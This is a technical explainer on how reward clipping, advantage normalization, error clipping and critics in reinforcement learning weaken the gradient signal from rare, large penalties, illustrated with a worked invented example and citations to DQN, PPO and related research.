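# Reward clipping, advantage normalization and the gradient signal from rare large penalties

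## How a penalty becomes a change in the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of an environment, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and people use it to train game-playing agents, simulated robots and large language models.

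Neural networks train badly on numbers of very different sizes, so practitioners compress nearly every quantity in the training loop by clipping rewards, rescaling errors, normalizing batches and capping the size of each update. Often this loses nothing important, but it causes problems when an action usually earns a small reward and very rarely leads to disaster. A designer who gives the disaster a huge negative reward expects the agent to avoid the action. Whether it does depends on how much of that penalty remains after all the compression.

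### Return, value and advantage

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing. In each state s it gives every action a a probability, written π(a|s). The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on, each later one multiplied by one more factor of γ, a discount between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the value of a state, V(s), as the expected return from following a fixed policy from that state, and the action value, Q(s,a), as the expected return from first taking action a there and following the policy thereafter. Both expectations average over all possible outcomes, including disasters, weighted by their probability. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

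Nobody hands the algorithm the true V, so it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. After a single step there is already something to check the critic's estimate against, namely the reward that arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The algorithm uses the TD error to determine which way to correct the critic and as a noisy estimate of the advantage of the action just taken. A penalty of size M enters the learning process as r = −M in a single TD error.

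### The policy gradient

Some algorithms change the policy directly by moving its parameters θ in the direction that raises expected return, called the policy gradient. Lambert derives this gradient in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Expected return is the sum, over possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its total reward, so differentiating it means differentiating the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the result is again an average over episodes that the agent can sample. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the policy's actions and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ.

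At this stage the total reward of the episode multiplies every term. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average unchanged and can make it less noisy. With V as the baseline the formula becomes

∇J = E[ Σ A(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s) ]

where J is the expected return, E is an average over episodes and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The advantage sets how hard to push, and its sign sets whether to push forwards or backwards. A real algorithm replaces the expectation with an average over a batch, a finite set of recorded steps.

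The probability p that the environment delivers the penalty is one of the terms that dropped out of the derivation. The advantage in a training run is also estimated from sampled rewards, so p never appears as a number in the update. A penalty therefore affects the policy only through how often it appears in batches and how large its numerical value is when it does.

### DQN and PPO

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested the deep Q-network (DQN) on seven Atari games. The network estimates the value of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it acts at random to explore, so there is no separate policy to adjust. A replay memory stores the most recent million transitions (state, action, reward, next state). At every step the algorithm draws 32 of them at random, computes the target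 r + γ max Q(s′,a′) for each, and moves the estimate towards the target in proportion to the TD error, which is the difference between the two. DQN is off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that a different policy, or an older version of the same one, produced.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and estimates an advantage for each step as a weighted sum of the TD errors from that step onwards. It then makes several passes through the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering the others, before it discards the data and collects more. Repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient objective can wreck a policy, so PPO tracks the ratio of each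 action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2.

Much language-model training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO drops the critic and, as Lambert describes, scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt.

### The order of operations

Between the environment and the changed policy, a reward passes through a fixed sequence of steps. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) reconstructs that sequence from OpenAI's official code:

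1. A reward wrapper, a piece of code that sits between environment and learner, rewrites the raw reward. For Atari games it keeps only the sign. For robotics tasks it divides the reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10.
2. The code computes a critic target, the number towards which it trains the critic.
3. It computes the advantage of each action from the TD errors. The critic target is this advantage plus the critic's old estimate, so steps 2 and 3 come out of one calculation.
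4. Advantage normalization subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. The official code does this separately in each minibatch, the slice of the batch that feeds one gradient step.
5. Ratio clipping removes a sample's gradient once the action's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours.
6. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the gradient of policy and critic together whenever its overall length exceeds 0.5.
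7. The optimizer, Adam, converts the gradient into parameter changes, scaling each parameter's step by a running record of how large its recent gradients were.

Each step in this list can affect only the steps after it. A wrapper that turns −100,000 into −1 acts first, so neither the critic nor the policy receives the larger number, and no later step can restore it. Normalization comes after the critic target, so even when it suppresses a penalty's effect on the policy's gradient, the critic still receives the penalty at whatever size the wrapper left it.

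Implementations differ in which steps they include. DQN has no advantages to normalize and no ratio to clip, so its chain goes from the wrapper to the target, the TD error and then the optimizer. Even within PPO, the list is a convention that people revise. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), for example, removes step 4 on the grounds that it inflates noise when the advantages are small.

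### The shortcut case

An invented example lets us put numbers on each step. An agent chooses once between a safe action and a shortcut. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The shortcut gives +1, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it gives −100,000 instead. All figures for this example are calculated from this setup, not taken from an experiment.

The shortcut's average reward is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100,000, or about −9.0, so the safe action is better by a wide margin. However, an agent that took the shortcut a thousand times would have about a 90% chance of never receiving the penalty.

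Each episode lasts one step, which removes discounting and later states from the picture. The policy has one parameter, a logit θ, and takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training starts at θ = 0, where that probability is one half. The value of the only state is then half of −9.0, or −4.5. At θ = 0 the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the shortcut and −0.5 for the safe action, so the three possible outcomes contribute as follows when the critic is exactly right:

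| Outcome | Chance per episode | Reward | Estimated advantage | Advantage × gradient of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0 | +4.5 | −2.25 |
| Shortcut, ordinary | 0.49995 | +1 | +5.5 | +2.75 |
| Shortcut, penalty | 0.00005 | −100,000 | −99,995.5 | about −49,998 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives −1.125 + 1.375 − 2.5, a true gradient of about −2.25. Following this negative gradient makes the shortcut less likely, as it should. The penalty contributes −2.5, and the other two terms sum to +0.25, which alone would push the policy towards the shortcut.

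A batch holds 2,048 episodes, to match the 2,048 steps that the official PPO code collects per update in its robotics settings. The policy takes the shortcut in about 1,024 of these episodes, and the expected number of penalties per batch is 0.1024. The chance that a batch contains at least one penalty is 9.7%.

### Never sampled, or sampled and shrunk

The other nine batches contain no penalty, which is one way its signal can be lost. With equal numbers of the two actions, each of these batches gives a gradient of +0.25. Reward processing doesn't cause this loss, because these batches have no large reward to process. The full-size estimate is still correct when averaged over enough batches, since the tenth batch has a large gradient in the opposite direction, but it is noisy. The next section measures that noise.

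How often the penalty appears also depends on the policy, because an agent that has learned to avoid the shortcut seldom receives it. If the agent took the shortcut only 1% of the time, a batch would contain about 20 shortcuts, and a penalty would appear in roughly one batch in 500.

A replay memory helps somewhat with this because, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes, it lets a rare experience be used in more than one update. In the shortcut case, a full memory of a million transitions, gathered at even odds, would hold about 50 penalties. With one minibatch of 32 per step, each penalty would enter about 32 updates before newer data overwrote it. By comparison, PPO in its robotics settings makes ten passes through a batch and then discards it. But uniform replay leaves the penalty's share of the data at 1 in 20,000, so only about one minibatch in 600 would include a penalty.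 Mnih and colleagues noted that their memory gives every transition equal importance, and suggested that a better scheme might favour the transitions from which the agent can learn the most.

One of the steps in the list can also discard the size of a penalty that does arrive in the batch. Suppose the wrapper keeps only the sign of each reward. The −100,000 becomes −1, the +1 stays the same, and the shortcut's average reward is now +0.9998. More data would only make the estimate of that average more precise, so the agent would still settle on the shortcut. Raising M would not help either, because −10,000,000 also becomes −1.

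Unlike clipping, normalization shrinks a large penalty by rescaling the whole batch. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always removes absolute scale, as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows in an appendix. Only the ratios among the centred values remain. A penalty still stands out within its batch, but the batch as a whole has no more weight in the update than a batch without one.

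The agent's behavior doesn't show whether a penalty was never sampled or was sampled and then shrunk, since the agent takes the shortcut in both cases. An unsampled penalty calls for more data, or for data deliberately enriched with penalties. If the penalty was shrunk, the team has to change the step that shrinks it, and collecting ten times as many episodes won't fix the problem.

### Effective penalty

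Clipped rewards, normalized advantages and capped gradients are in different units, so comparing how much each method shrinks a penalty requires a common measure. One such measure is the effective penalty, the size an uncompressed penalty would need to have the same expected effect on learning as the compressed one. It is meaningful only relative to the ordinary rewards. Halving every reward in every batch would change the speed of learning but not the preference between the two actions, so the comparison keeps the shortcut's ordinary reward at +1.

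Under the sign-only wrapper the effective penalty in the shortcut case is 1. A wrapper that simply cut rewards off at −10 would make it 10. For any effective penalty E, the expected gradient at θ = 0 is

0.25 × (0.9999 − 0.0001 × E)

which gives −2.25 at the full 100,000, +0.249725 at 10 and +0.24995 at 1. The last two are almost indistinguishable from having no penalty at all.

The expression crosses zero at E = 9,999. The expected update moves the policy away from the shortcut when E is above that value, though more slowly than the raw penalty would, and towards the shortcut when E is below it. In this case, a wrapper can therefore compress the penalty about tenfold before the agent learns the opposite of what the designer intended, but the sign-only wrapper compresses it by a factor of 100,000.

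## The gradient when the penalty is kept at full size

When the penalty is kept at full size, the −100,000 enters the advantage unchanged, and the advantage multiplies the gradient of the log-probability without normalization or clipping. The classic algorithm that works this way is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents it as the policy-gradient formula with the expected return after each action replaced by a single sampled return. The sampled return is right on average, so the gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches equals the true gradient. The estimate is also noisy, and a rare large penalty makes it extremely noisy.

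### Mean, standard deviation and their ratio

Take an action that occurs n times in a batch, and look only at the penalty's share of the gradient. Each time the agent takes the action, the penalty contributes −M with probability p and 0 otherwise. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the contribution has mean −pM and variance M²p(1 − p). Averaging n independent contributions leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by n:

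mean = −pM

standard deviation = M√(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ M√(p/n)

The gradient of the log-probability multiplies both lines equally, so it has no effect on their ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ pM / (M√(p/n)) = √(np)

The product np is the expected number of penalties in the batch. M has cancelled because the penalty's share of the gradient is the number of penalties multiplied by a constant, so its relative error is the same as that of the count. If a rare event occurs k times on average, the actual count typically differs from k by about √k, whatever the size of the penalty. With k = 100, the count is accurate to about 10%. With k = 0.1, it is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1, so it is off by at least 100%.

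In the shortcut case, n is about 1,024 and np is 0.1024, so the ratio for the penalty's share of the gradient is 0.32. The ordinary +1 has the opposite effect and lowers the ratio for the whole gradient to 0.29, with a mean of −2.25 and a standard deviation of 7.8.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves a more general bound. The ratio for a gradient estimated from G samples is at most √G times the square root of the reward variance, divided by the reward noise. In the shortcut case, the reward variance can be taken as the spread between the two actions' average rewards (a standard deviation of 4.5), and the noise as the random variation in reward after the choice (about 707, averaged over both actions). With G = 2,048 the bound is also 0.29, so the plain estimate already reaches it.

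### A larger penalty does not make up for rarity

If the agent keeps taking the shortcut, a designer may try raising M. The table shows the effect at θ = 0 with 2,048 episodes per batch and an exact critic.

| Penalty size M | Probability p | Mean gradient | Standard deviation across batches | Ratio | Batches without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.25 | 7.8 | 0.29 | 90% |
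| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −24.8 | 78 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | −2.25 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 0.003% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.25 | 78 | 0.029 | 99.9% |

Multiplying M by ten makes the average push away from the shortcut eleven times as strong, but the noise also grows tenfold, and nine batches in ten still contain no penalty. The last two rows have the same expected penalty per shortcut and the same mean gradient as the first. Only the rarity of the penalty differs, and the ratio differs by a factor of a hundred between them.

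M does matter up to a point, because the penalty has to outweigh the ordinary reward. With an ordinary reward of 1 and a penalty that costs more than that on average, the ratio for the whole gradient is roughly

√(np) × (1 − 1/(pM))

The second factor is zero at M = 10,000, close to the break-even point of 9,999 from the previous section. It is 0.5 at 20,000 and 0.9 at 100,000, and it approaches 1 as M grows further. M therefore determines which way the average gradient points. Once M is well above 10,000, the clarity of the signal depends almost entirely on np, so designers who want a clearer signal have to change n or p.

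### Single batches

A penalty-free batch, as before, gives a gradient of +0.25. Replace one of its ordinary shortcuts with a penalty and the gradient falls by 50,000/2,048, or about 24.4, to −24.2. Two penalties, which happen in about one batch in 200, give −48.6. The number of penalties averages 0.1024, so the mean gradient is

0.25 − 0.1024 × 24.4 = −2.25

which is exactly the true gradient. No individual batch gives anything like −2.25, though. Nine in ten are wrong in sign and about a ninth of the right size, and the tenth is right in sign and more than ten times too large.

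*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that adding zero-mean noise to the rewards leaves REINFORCE unbiased. The shortcut's reward can be treated as a fixed −9.0 plus zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 1,000. The theorem assumes the same noise at every step, whereas here only the shortcut is noisy, but the reasoning about the mean still applies because the noise averages to zero for each action. However, the learner has to detect a difference of 9 between two actions through noise about a hundred times larger.

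The effect on the policy depends on the step size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no other safeguards, nine clean batches raise θ from 0 to about 0.22 and the probability of the shortcut from 50% to 56%. If the tenth batch contains a penalty, the next update cuts that probability to 13%. The agent in this example has one parameter and one state, so the large change is at least in a useful direction. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many states, so an update this large also disturbs behavior unrelated to the shortcut. This is the practical reason for compressing rewards and gradients. The problem is not limited to invented examples, since researchers have measured heavy-tailed gradients in PPO.

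Standard errors estimated from a single batch are also misleading. In a penalty-free batch the individual contributions are −2.25 and +2.75, which gives an estimated standard error of 0.055. The gradient of +0.25 is then four and a half standard errors from zero and looks reliable, even though it points toward the shortcut. A batch with one penalty is more informative, but its gradient of −24.2 has an estimated standard error of 24.4 and is easy to dismiss as noise. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) makes the general point for simulated control systems that an accurate estimate of the gradient's variance can take a prohibitive number of trajectories, and that an estimate from a modest number can misrepresent how training behaves. Han and Yang therefore calculate the variance exactly where possible.

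More data fixes this, with the signal-to-noise ratio growing as the square root of the batch size. Pooling ten batches isn't enough, because they still have a 36% chance of containing no penalty. For the ratio in the penalty's share of the gradient to reach 3, np, the expected number of penalties, has to be 9. That takes 90,000 shortcuts, or 180,000 episodes if the policy takes the shortcut half the time, which is about 88 times the original batch. The ratio for the whole gradient is then 2.7. A batch of that size typically contains between 6 and 12 penalties. The chance that it contains none, which would again push the policy towards the shortcut, is about 1 in 8,000.

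### What a baseline can remove

Policy gradients are known to have high variance. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline such as V(s), but this does very little to reduce the variance from a rare, large penalty kept at full size.

An ordinary shortcut and a disastrous one start from the same state and action, so a baseline subtracts the same number from both returns and they remain 100,001 apart. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) prove this in general form in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if the algorithm knew the true expected return after each step, and it depends on the baseline. The second comes from using a sampled return instead of the expected one, and it is the same for every baseline.

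In the shortcut case with no baseline, the variance of a single episode's contribution to the gradient is about 124,995. The choice between the two actions accounts for 5 of that, and the random outcome of the shortcut accounts for the other 124,990. Subtracting V = −4.5 removes the 5.

A better baseline doesn't help either. Greensmith and colleagues show that the usual choice, the average value V, doesn't always minimize variance. With two actions, the best constant baseline weights each action's average reward by the probability of the *other* action, which equals V when the actions are equally likely. If the agent takes the shortcut 1% of the time, V is −0.09 and the best baseline is −8.9, but switching to the best baseline would remove less than 1 from a variance of about 9,800.

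Some researchers let the baseline depend on the action as well as the state. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined how much this could help. They divide the variance into three parts, which come from the states the agent happens to visit, the action it samples in each state, and what happens after that action. Both kinds of baseline reduce only the part that comes from sampling the action. On a simulated humanoid, with plain discounted returns as the advantage estimate, a state-dependent baseline already made this part much smaller than the variance from what happens afterward, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total variance only slightly more.

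Tucker and colleagues do expect an action-dependent baseline to help in a grid world with a cliff, where one wrong step brings a large negative reward. Stepping off the cliff is reliably bad, so the action predicts the loss, and a baseline that takes the action as input can subtract it. The shortcut also risks a large penalty, but it is nearly always harmless. Whether the penalty occurs depends on something that happens after the choice, so no function of state and action can predict when it will.

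### A critic in place of the sampled return

The algorithm can remove noise that arises after the action only by replacing the sampled outcome with a prediction of it. A critic can supply that prediction, which is a different use of the critic from serving as a baseline.

This cannot happen in the one-step version of the shortcut case, because the penalty arrives in the same step as the action and goes straight into the TD error. Suppose instead that the shortcut leads to a second state, where the agent has nothing to decide, and that the +1 or the −100,000 arrives one step later, with a discount of 1. An accurate critic assigns −9.0 to the second state and −4.5 to the first. The TD error for choosing the shortcut is then always −9.0 + 4.5 = −4.5, whether or not the penalty follows. Multiplied by 0.5, this contributes −2.25, and the safe action contributes the same amount. If the algorithm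 uses only this first TD error as the advantage, every batch gives exactly the true gradient.

PPO normally adds the later TD errors too, each with a smaller weight, and this reintroduces the noise because the second TD error contains the actual penalty. If that error has weight λ, the noise in the gradient is λ times what it would be without the critic. At λ = 0.95, the standard deviation falls only from 7.8 to 7.4. At λ = 0, it falls to zero, but the algorithm then relies entirely on the critic.

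The critic may also be wrong. Suppose it has never been trained on the penalty and assigns +1 to the second state and +0.5 to the first. With λ = 0, the policy's gradient is then +0.25 in every batch, including those that contain a penalty, where the −100,000 changes only the critic. Tucker and colleagues note that an advantage estimate that stops after a finite number of steps and fills in the rest with a value function is biased unless that value function is exactly right, which they say never happens in practice.

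Greensmith and colleagues measure this trade-off with the expected squared error of the gradient, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. They use it to look for better value functions, and they find that a function that differs from the true value sometimes gives a lower error. For rare penalties I would not trust this measure on its own, because a gradient that always points towards the shortcut can score better than one that is right on average. The plain estimate has no bias and a variance of 61 per batch, so its error is 61. The ignorant critic has no variance and a bias of 2.5, so its error is 6.25, about a tenth as large.

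A critic can learn the true value of −9.0, but only from the same rare events. Its estimate from n visits to the second state is off by about 1,000/√n. After one batch the error is about 31, more than three times the size of the value itself. A critic that simply averaged the rewards in a single batch would estimate +1 nine times in ten, and about −97 when the batch contained one penalty. The relative error depends on np, as the gradient's does. PPO discards each batch after use, but a critic that changes slowly retains information from earlier batches and can in effect average over the last 88 batches. That works well here because the value of the second state never changes. In a longer task the value depends on what the agent does next, so old experience goes out of date as the policy improves.

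Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, tested how hard such values are to learn. They built random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the environment entered with probability 0.001 at each step. The rare state gave a positive reward, rather than a penalty, of 10,000 on average, so probability times size was 10, as in the shortcut case. They compared ordinary TD learning with two methods that sample the rare event more often and correct for doing so. To make the comparison fair, they gave ordinary TD learning 2,300 transitions for each one the other methods received, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. Over 70 runs, its value estimates still had larger errors than theirs.

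Frank and colleagues' second test was closer to a real penalty. An agent ran a telecommunications network between ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years and undelivered traffic brought a very large penalty. Because rewards ranged from −10 million to 100,000, they had to start with a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁵, about 0.00003. The estimates from ordinary TD learning swung widely and converged slowly, though on longer runs they reached the same value as the alternative method. This fits the arithmetic, which implies that learning from rare events at full size eventually gets the right answer but takes a long time.

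### The penalty becomes rarer as the policy learns

In the experiments of Frank and colleagues, rare events occurred with the same probability whatever the agent did. But an agent that learns to avoid the shortcut seldom receives the penalty, so its gradient estimates get noisier. If q is the probability of taking the shortcut, a batch of N episodes contains about Nq shortcuts, and the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √(Nqp). The ratio is 0.13 at q = 10% and 0.04 at q = 1%. At q = 1%, raising the expected number of penalties per batch back to 9 would take 9 million episodes.

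Han and Yang find the same tendency in linear and polynomial control systems with no rare disasters. They track the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared size of the true gradient, which is the inverse square of the ratio used here. Their measure typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, and it can grow without limit as the policy stops exploring. In the shortcut case, its value for a single episode rises from about 25,000 at q = 50% to 1.2 million at q = 1%.

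On average, the agent does not relapse during long stretches without a penalty, even though it then has only the +1 to learn from. The pull towards the shortcut comes from ordinary shortcuts, which become rarer at the same rate as the penalties. Whatever the value of q, the upward drift between one penalty and the next is about a tenth of the downward push from a penalty. But as q falls, the pushes become larger as well as rarer, so learning turns into long quiet periods with an occasional large update. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − q for the shortcut, so a single penalty gives a gradient of about −24 at q = 50% and about −48 at q = 1%.

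Language models show the first half of this pattern. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it, so bad outputs receive fewer direct updates as the model improves. They trained a small model, DistilGPT2, on a single prompt with answers of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. PPO and a version of REINFORCE cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. A method that deliberately sampled bad outputs kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. The experiment had no enormous penalties, and an output's content determined its reward, so low rewards were rare only because the policy rarely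 produced bad outputs.

Zhao and colleagues note that even a one-in-a-million failure rate is a large risk for a system that answers billions of queries. Failures that rare will seldom appear in an ordinary batch. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, consider the limiting case, in which the worst outcomes have not yet occurred in the data. They minimize the average of the worst losses instead of maximizing expected return, and they extrapolate from losses that are large but not extreme. The shortcut case has no such losses, because every reward is +1 until the first −100,000. Until then, the data are identical to those from a perfectly safe shortcut.

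## Clipping rewards and errors in DQN-style agents

DQN has no separate policy, so a penalty changes its behavior only through the value estimates. Two kinds of clipping can reduce the penalty's effect on those estimates. Reward clipping limits the raw reward before the TD error is computed, and error clipping limits the TD error itself.

### What the two versions of DQN clipped

When training their 2013 agent, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left rewards of zero unchanged. They evaluated the agent on the unmodified games.

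"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" clipped rewards because the games keep score on very different scales. An expert human player scored 31 in Breakout and 28,010 in Seaquest. The gradient is proportional to the TD error, which grows with the rewards, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too large or too small for another. Clipping allowed one learning rate for all seven games. The paper acknowledges that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. It includes no unclipped agent for comparison, so its results don't show how much clipping hurt.

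The 2013 agent minimized the squared TD error without limiting the error. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the second version, published in 2015, as clipping both rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1. The aim was again to make one group of settings work for games whose rewards differ widely in size and frequency. Clipping to this range and keeping only the sign give different results only for nonzero rewards smaller than 1 in size, so the two rules are the same in the shortcut case.

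Large errors produce large updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that, because deep networks are highly non-linear, a large update can move the parameters into a region where the error is high. The shortcut case shows a related problem even without a network. Suppose the agent keeps one number as its estimate of the shortcut's value and moves it by 0.001 times the TD error after each shortcut. A full-size penalty takes the estimate from +1 to −99. Each ordinary shortcut then closes 0.1% of the remaining gap to +1, so the estimate is positive again after about 4,600 of them. The next penalty is on average 10,000 shortcuts away, so the estimate is positive for more than half of these updates, even though its long-run average is the correct −9.0.

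A smaller learning rate fixes this but slows learning. Keeping the estimate's typical fluctuation to about 3 requires a rate of about 0.00002, close to the 0.00003 that Frank and colleagues started with in their telecommunications network. At that rate, the agent needs tens of thousands of updates to learn even the ordinary +1.

### Frequency instead of sum

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a single ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. DQN clips this to +1, the same as any other positive reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues object that clipping makes the agent maximize how often it gets rewards rather than their sum. They call this "a good heuristic in Atari" but say it does not generalize to other domains. More importantly, they argue, clipping changes the objective and sometimes leads to qualitatively different behavior. They propose Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets instead.

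When rewards include penalties, the clipped agent maximizes the number of positive rewards minus the number of negative ones. It therefore values the shortcut at +0.9998 and prefers it to the safe action. It would keep preferring the shortcut until the penalty came more than half the time. With the true rewards, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once the penalty comes more often than about 1 time in 100,000. At any probability between those two thresholds, a clipped agent that has learned its values perfectly makes the wrong choice.

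Clipping also distorts comparisons between guaranteed penalties. If an agent receives −1 twice on one route and −100,000 once on another, the clipped totals are −2 and −1, so the agent chooses the route with the −100,000 penalty.

Widening the clipping range to [−c, c] helps only in proportion to c. The agent still prefers the shortcut when the penalty probability is below 1/(1 + c), which is 1 in 11 at c = 10. For the agent to avoid the shortcut in the original example, c must exceed the break-even point of 9,999, but a range that wide also lets through errors thousands of times larger than those the clip was meant to stop.

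### When the sign is enough

The Atari agents learned to play well with clipped rewards. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) gives a good argument for why this can work, using cliff world, a grid with a cliff like the one that Tucker and colleagues considered. The agent walks along the edge towards a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. Stepping off the cliff brings a large negative reward and sends the agent back to the start.

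To solve this problem, the agent only has to learn that stepping off the cliff is worse than stepping towards the goal, not how much worse. A squared error makes the network use much of its limited capacity to estimate the size of the loss from falling, which can make it rank actions wrongly in other states. Patterson and colleagues make this argument against squared errors, but it also supports clipping the reward. Even if the reward for falling is clipped to −1, the same as for any other step, falling is still worse because the agent loses its progress.

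The argument depends on the action reliably leading to the fall. If the shortcut always led to the −100,000 penalty, a clipped reward of −1 would be enough to make the agent choose the safe action.

When falls happen partly by chance, the agent needs the size of the penalty as well as its sign, because it has to weigh a small gain against a possible large loss. Suppose that wind sometimes blows the agent off the edge, and that the route along the edge is two steps shorter than a safe one. If a fall gives a reward of −100 and wastes six steps, the edge route is better only when fewer than about 1.9% of attempts end in a fall. If the wrapper clips the −100 to −1, the agent takes the edge route whenever fewer than about 22% of attempts end in a fall.

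### Clipping the error instead

Reward clipping discards the size of the penalty. Clipping only the TD errors leaves the rewards unchanged, but it does no better in the shortcut case.

Programmers often describe error clipping as using a Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. With a threshold τ, Patterson and colleagues define it as

loss(δ) = δ² if |δ| ≤ τ, and 2τ|δ| − τ² otherwise

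The gradient of the Huber loss grows with the error δ up to the threshold τ and stays constant beyond it. Clipping δ to the range from −τ to τ gives the same gradient, apart from a constant factor.

Let q be the estimated value of the shortcut. The episode ends after one reward, so the target is the reward itself and the TD error is r − q. An ordinary shortcut gives an error of 1 − q. A penalty gives about −100,000 − q, which the clip turns into −1 when τ is 1. The estimate settles where the average update is zero:

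0.9999 × (1 − q) − 0.0001 × 1 = 0

q = 1 − 0.0001/0.9999 ≈ +0.9999

The rewards in this calculation are at full size, and yet the agent values the shortcut at almost exactly +1. For any penalty larger than the threshold and any probability p below one half, the result is

q = 1 − τp/(1 − p)

The penalty size M does not appear. With τ = 1, q stays positive until p reaches one half. At p = 1 in 10,000, τ has to exceed 9,999 to make q negative. Both limits are the same as under reward clipping.

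These limits match because of how the Huber loss depends on its threshold. With a very large threshold, the loss is a squared error, and the mean, −9.0, minimizes it. With a very small threshold, it is close to an absolute error, which the median minimizes. The median here is +1, because more than half of all shortcuts give a reward of +1. A threshold of 1 is tiny next to a penalty of 100,000, so the estimate ends up near the median.

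Error clipping shrinks the penalty more than reward clipping does. Once the estimate is close to +1, a clipped error of −1 pulls it towards a target of about 0, as though the disaster had earned no reward. The effective penalty is about 0.0001, compared with 1 under reward clipping. An agent that clips both, as the 2015 DQN did, also settles at +0.9999, because the penalty's error is still about −2 after reward clipping and error clipping halves it to about −1.

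The estimate goes wrong even if q starts at the correct value of −9.0. An ordinary shortcut then gives an error of 10, which clipping reduces to 1. The estimate gets 9,999 clipped errors of +1 for every one of −1, so it rises until the agent prefers the shortcut.

This calculation is exact only because the episode lasts one step. In longer tasks, the target includes the network's estimate of the next state's value, which changes during training. Patterson and colleagues point out that DQN with clipped errors does not minimize any known loss function, and that where its estimates end up is an open question. They add that, in practice, clipping improved stability on some problems but did not help consistently across a wider set.

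### Averaging before clipping

The order of clipping and averaging matters. DQN clips each sampled TD error and then averages the results. Patterson and colleagues propose averaging first, by applying the Huber loss to a state's expected TD error, called the Bellman error.

For the shortcut, the expected error is −9.0 − q, which is zero only when q is −9.0. Clipping this expected error can slow the estimate's movement but can't change its direction or where it stops. More generally, if every state has its own estimate, the squared and Huber versions of this loss have the same solution, the true expected return. The solutions differ only when states share parameters and the network cannot fit them all. The squared loss then gives more weight to the states with the largest errors. In one problem with two states that the agent could not tell apart, Patterson and colleagues found that the squared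 loss's solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber loss's.

An expected error is harder to obtain than a sampled one, because the agent sees only one outcome each time it takes a shortcut. Patterson and colleagues therefore train a second function to predict the average TD error in each state, and clip its prediction before using it to correct the value estimate. They train this second function by ordinary regression on unclipped errors, so it learns from the full-size penalty.

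This protects the value estimate from a single huge update but does not make the penalty easier to learn. If the value estimate is +1, the true average error is −10. The second function must learn this average from the same rare events as any critic, and it needs about 90,000 shortcuts to estimate it to within about 3. The clipped correction can't move the value estimate in the right direction until the second function has learned that the average error is negative.

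Their experiments include a problem, called Outlier, with a rare large penalty. Each episode has a 1% chance of ending immediately with a reward of −1,000. Otherwise the agent enters the middle of a chain of 49 states and moves at random. The agent represents all the states with only five features. The penalty's probability times its size is 10, as in the shortcut case, but the penalty is a hundred times more common.

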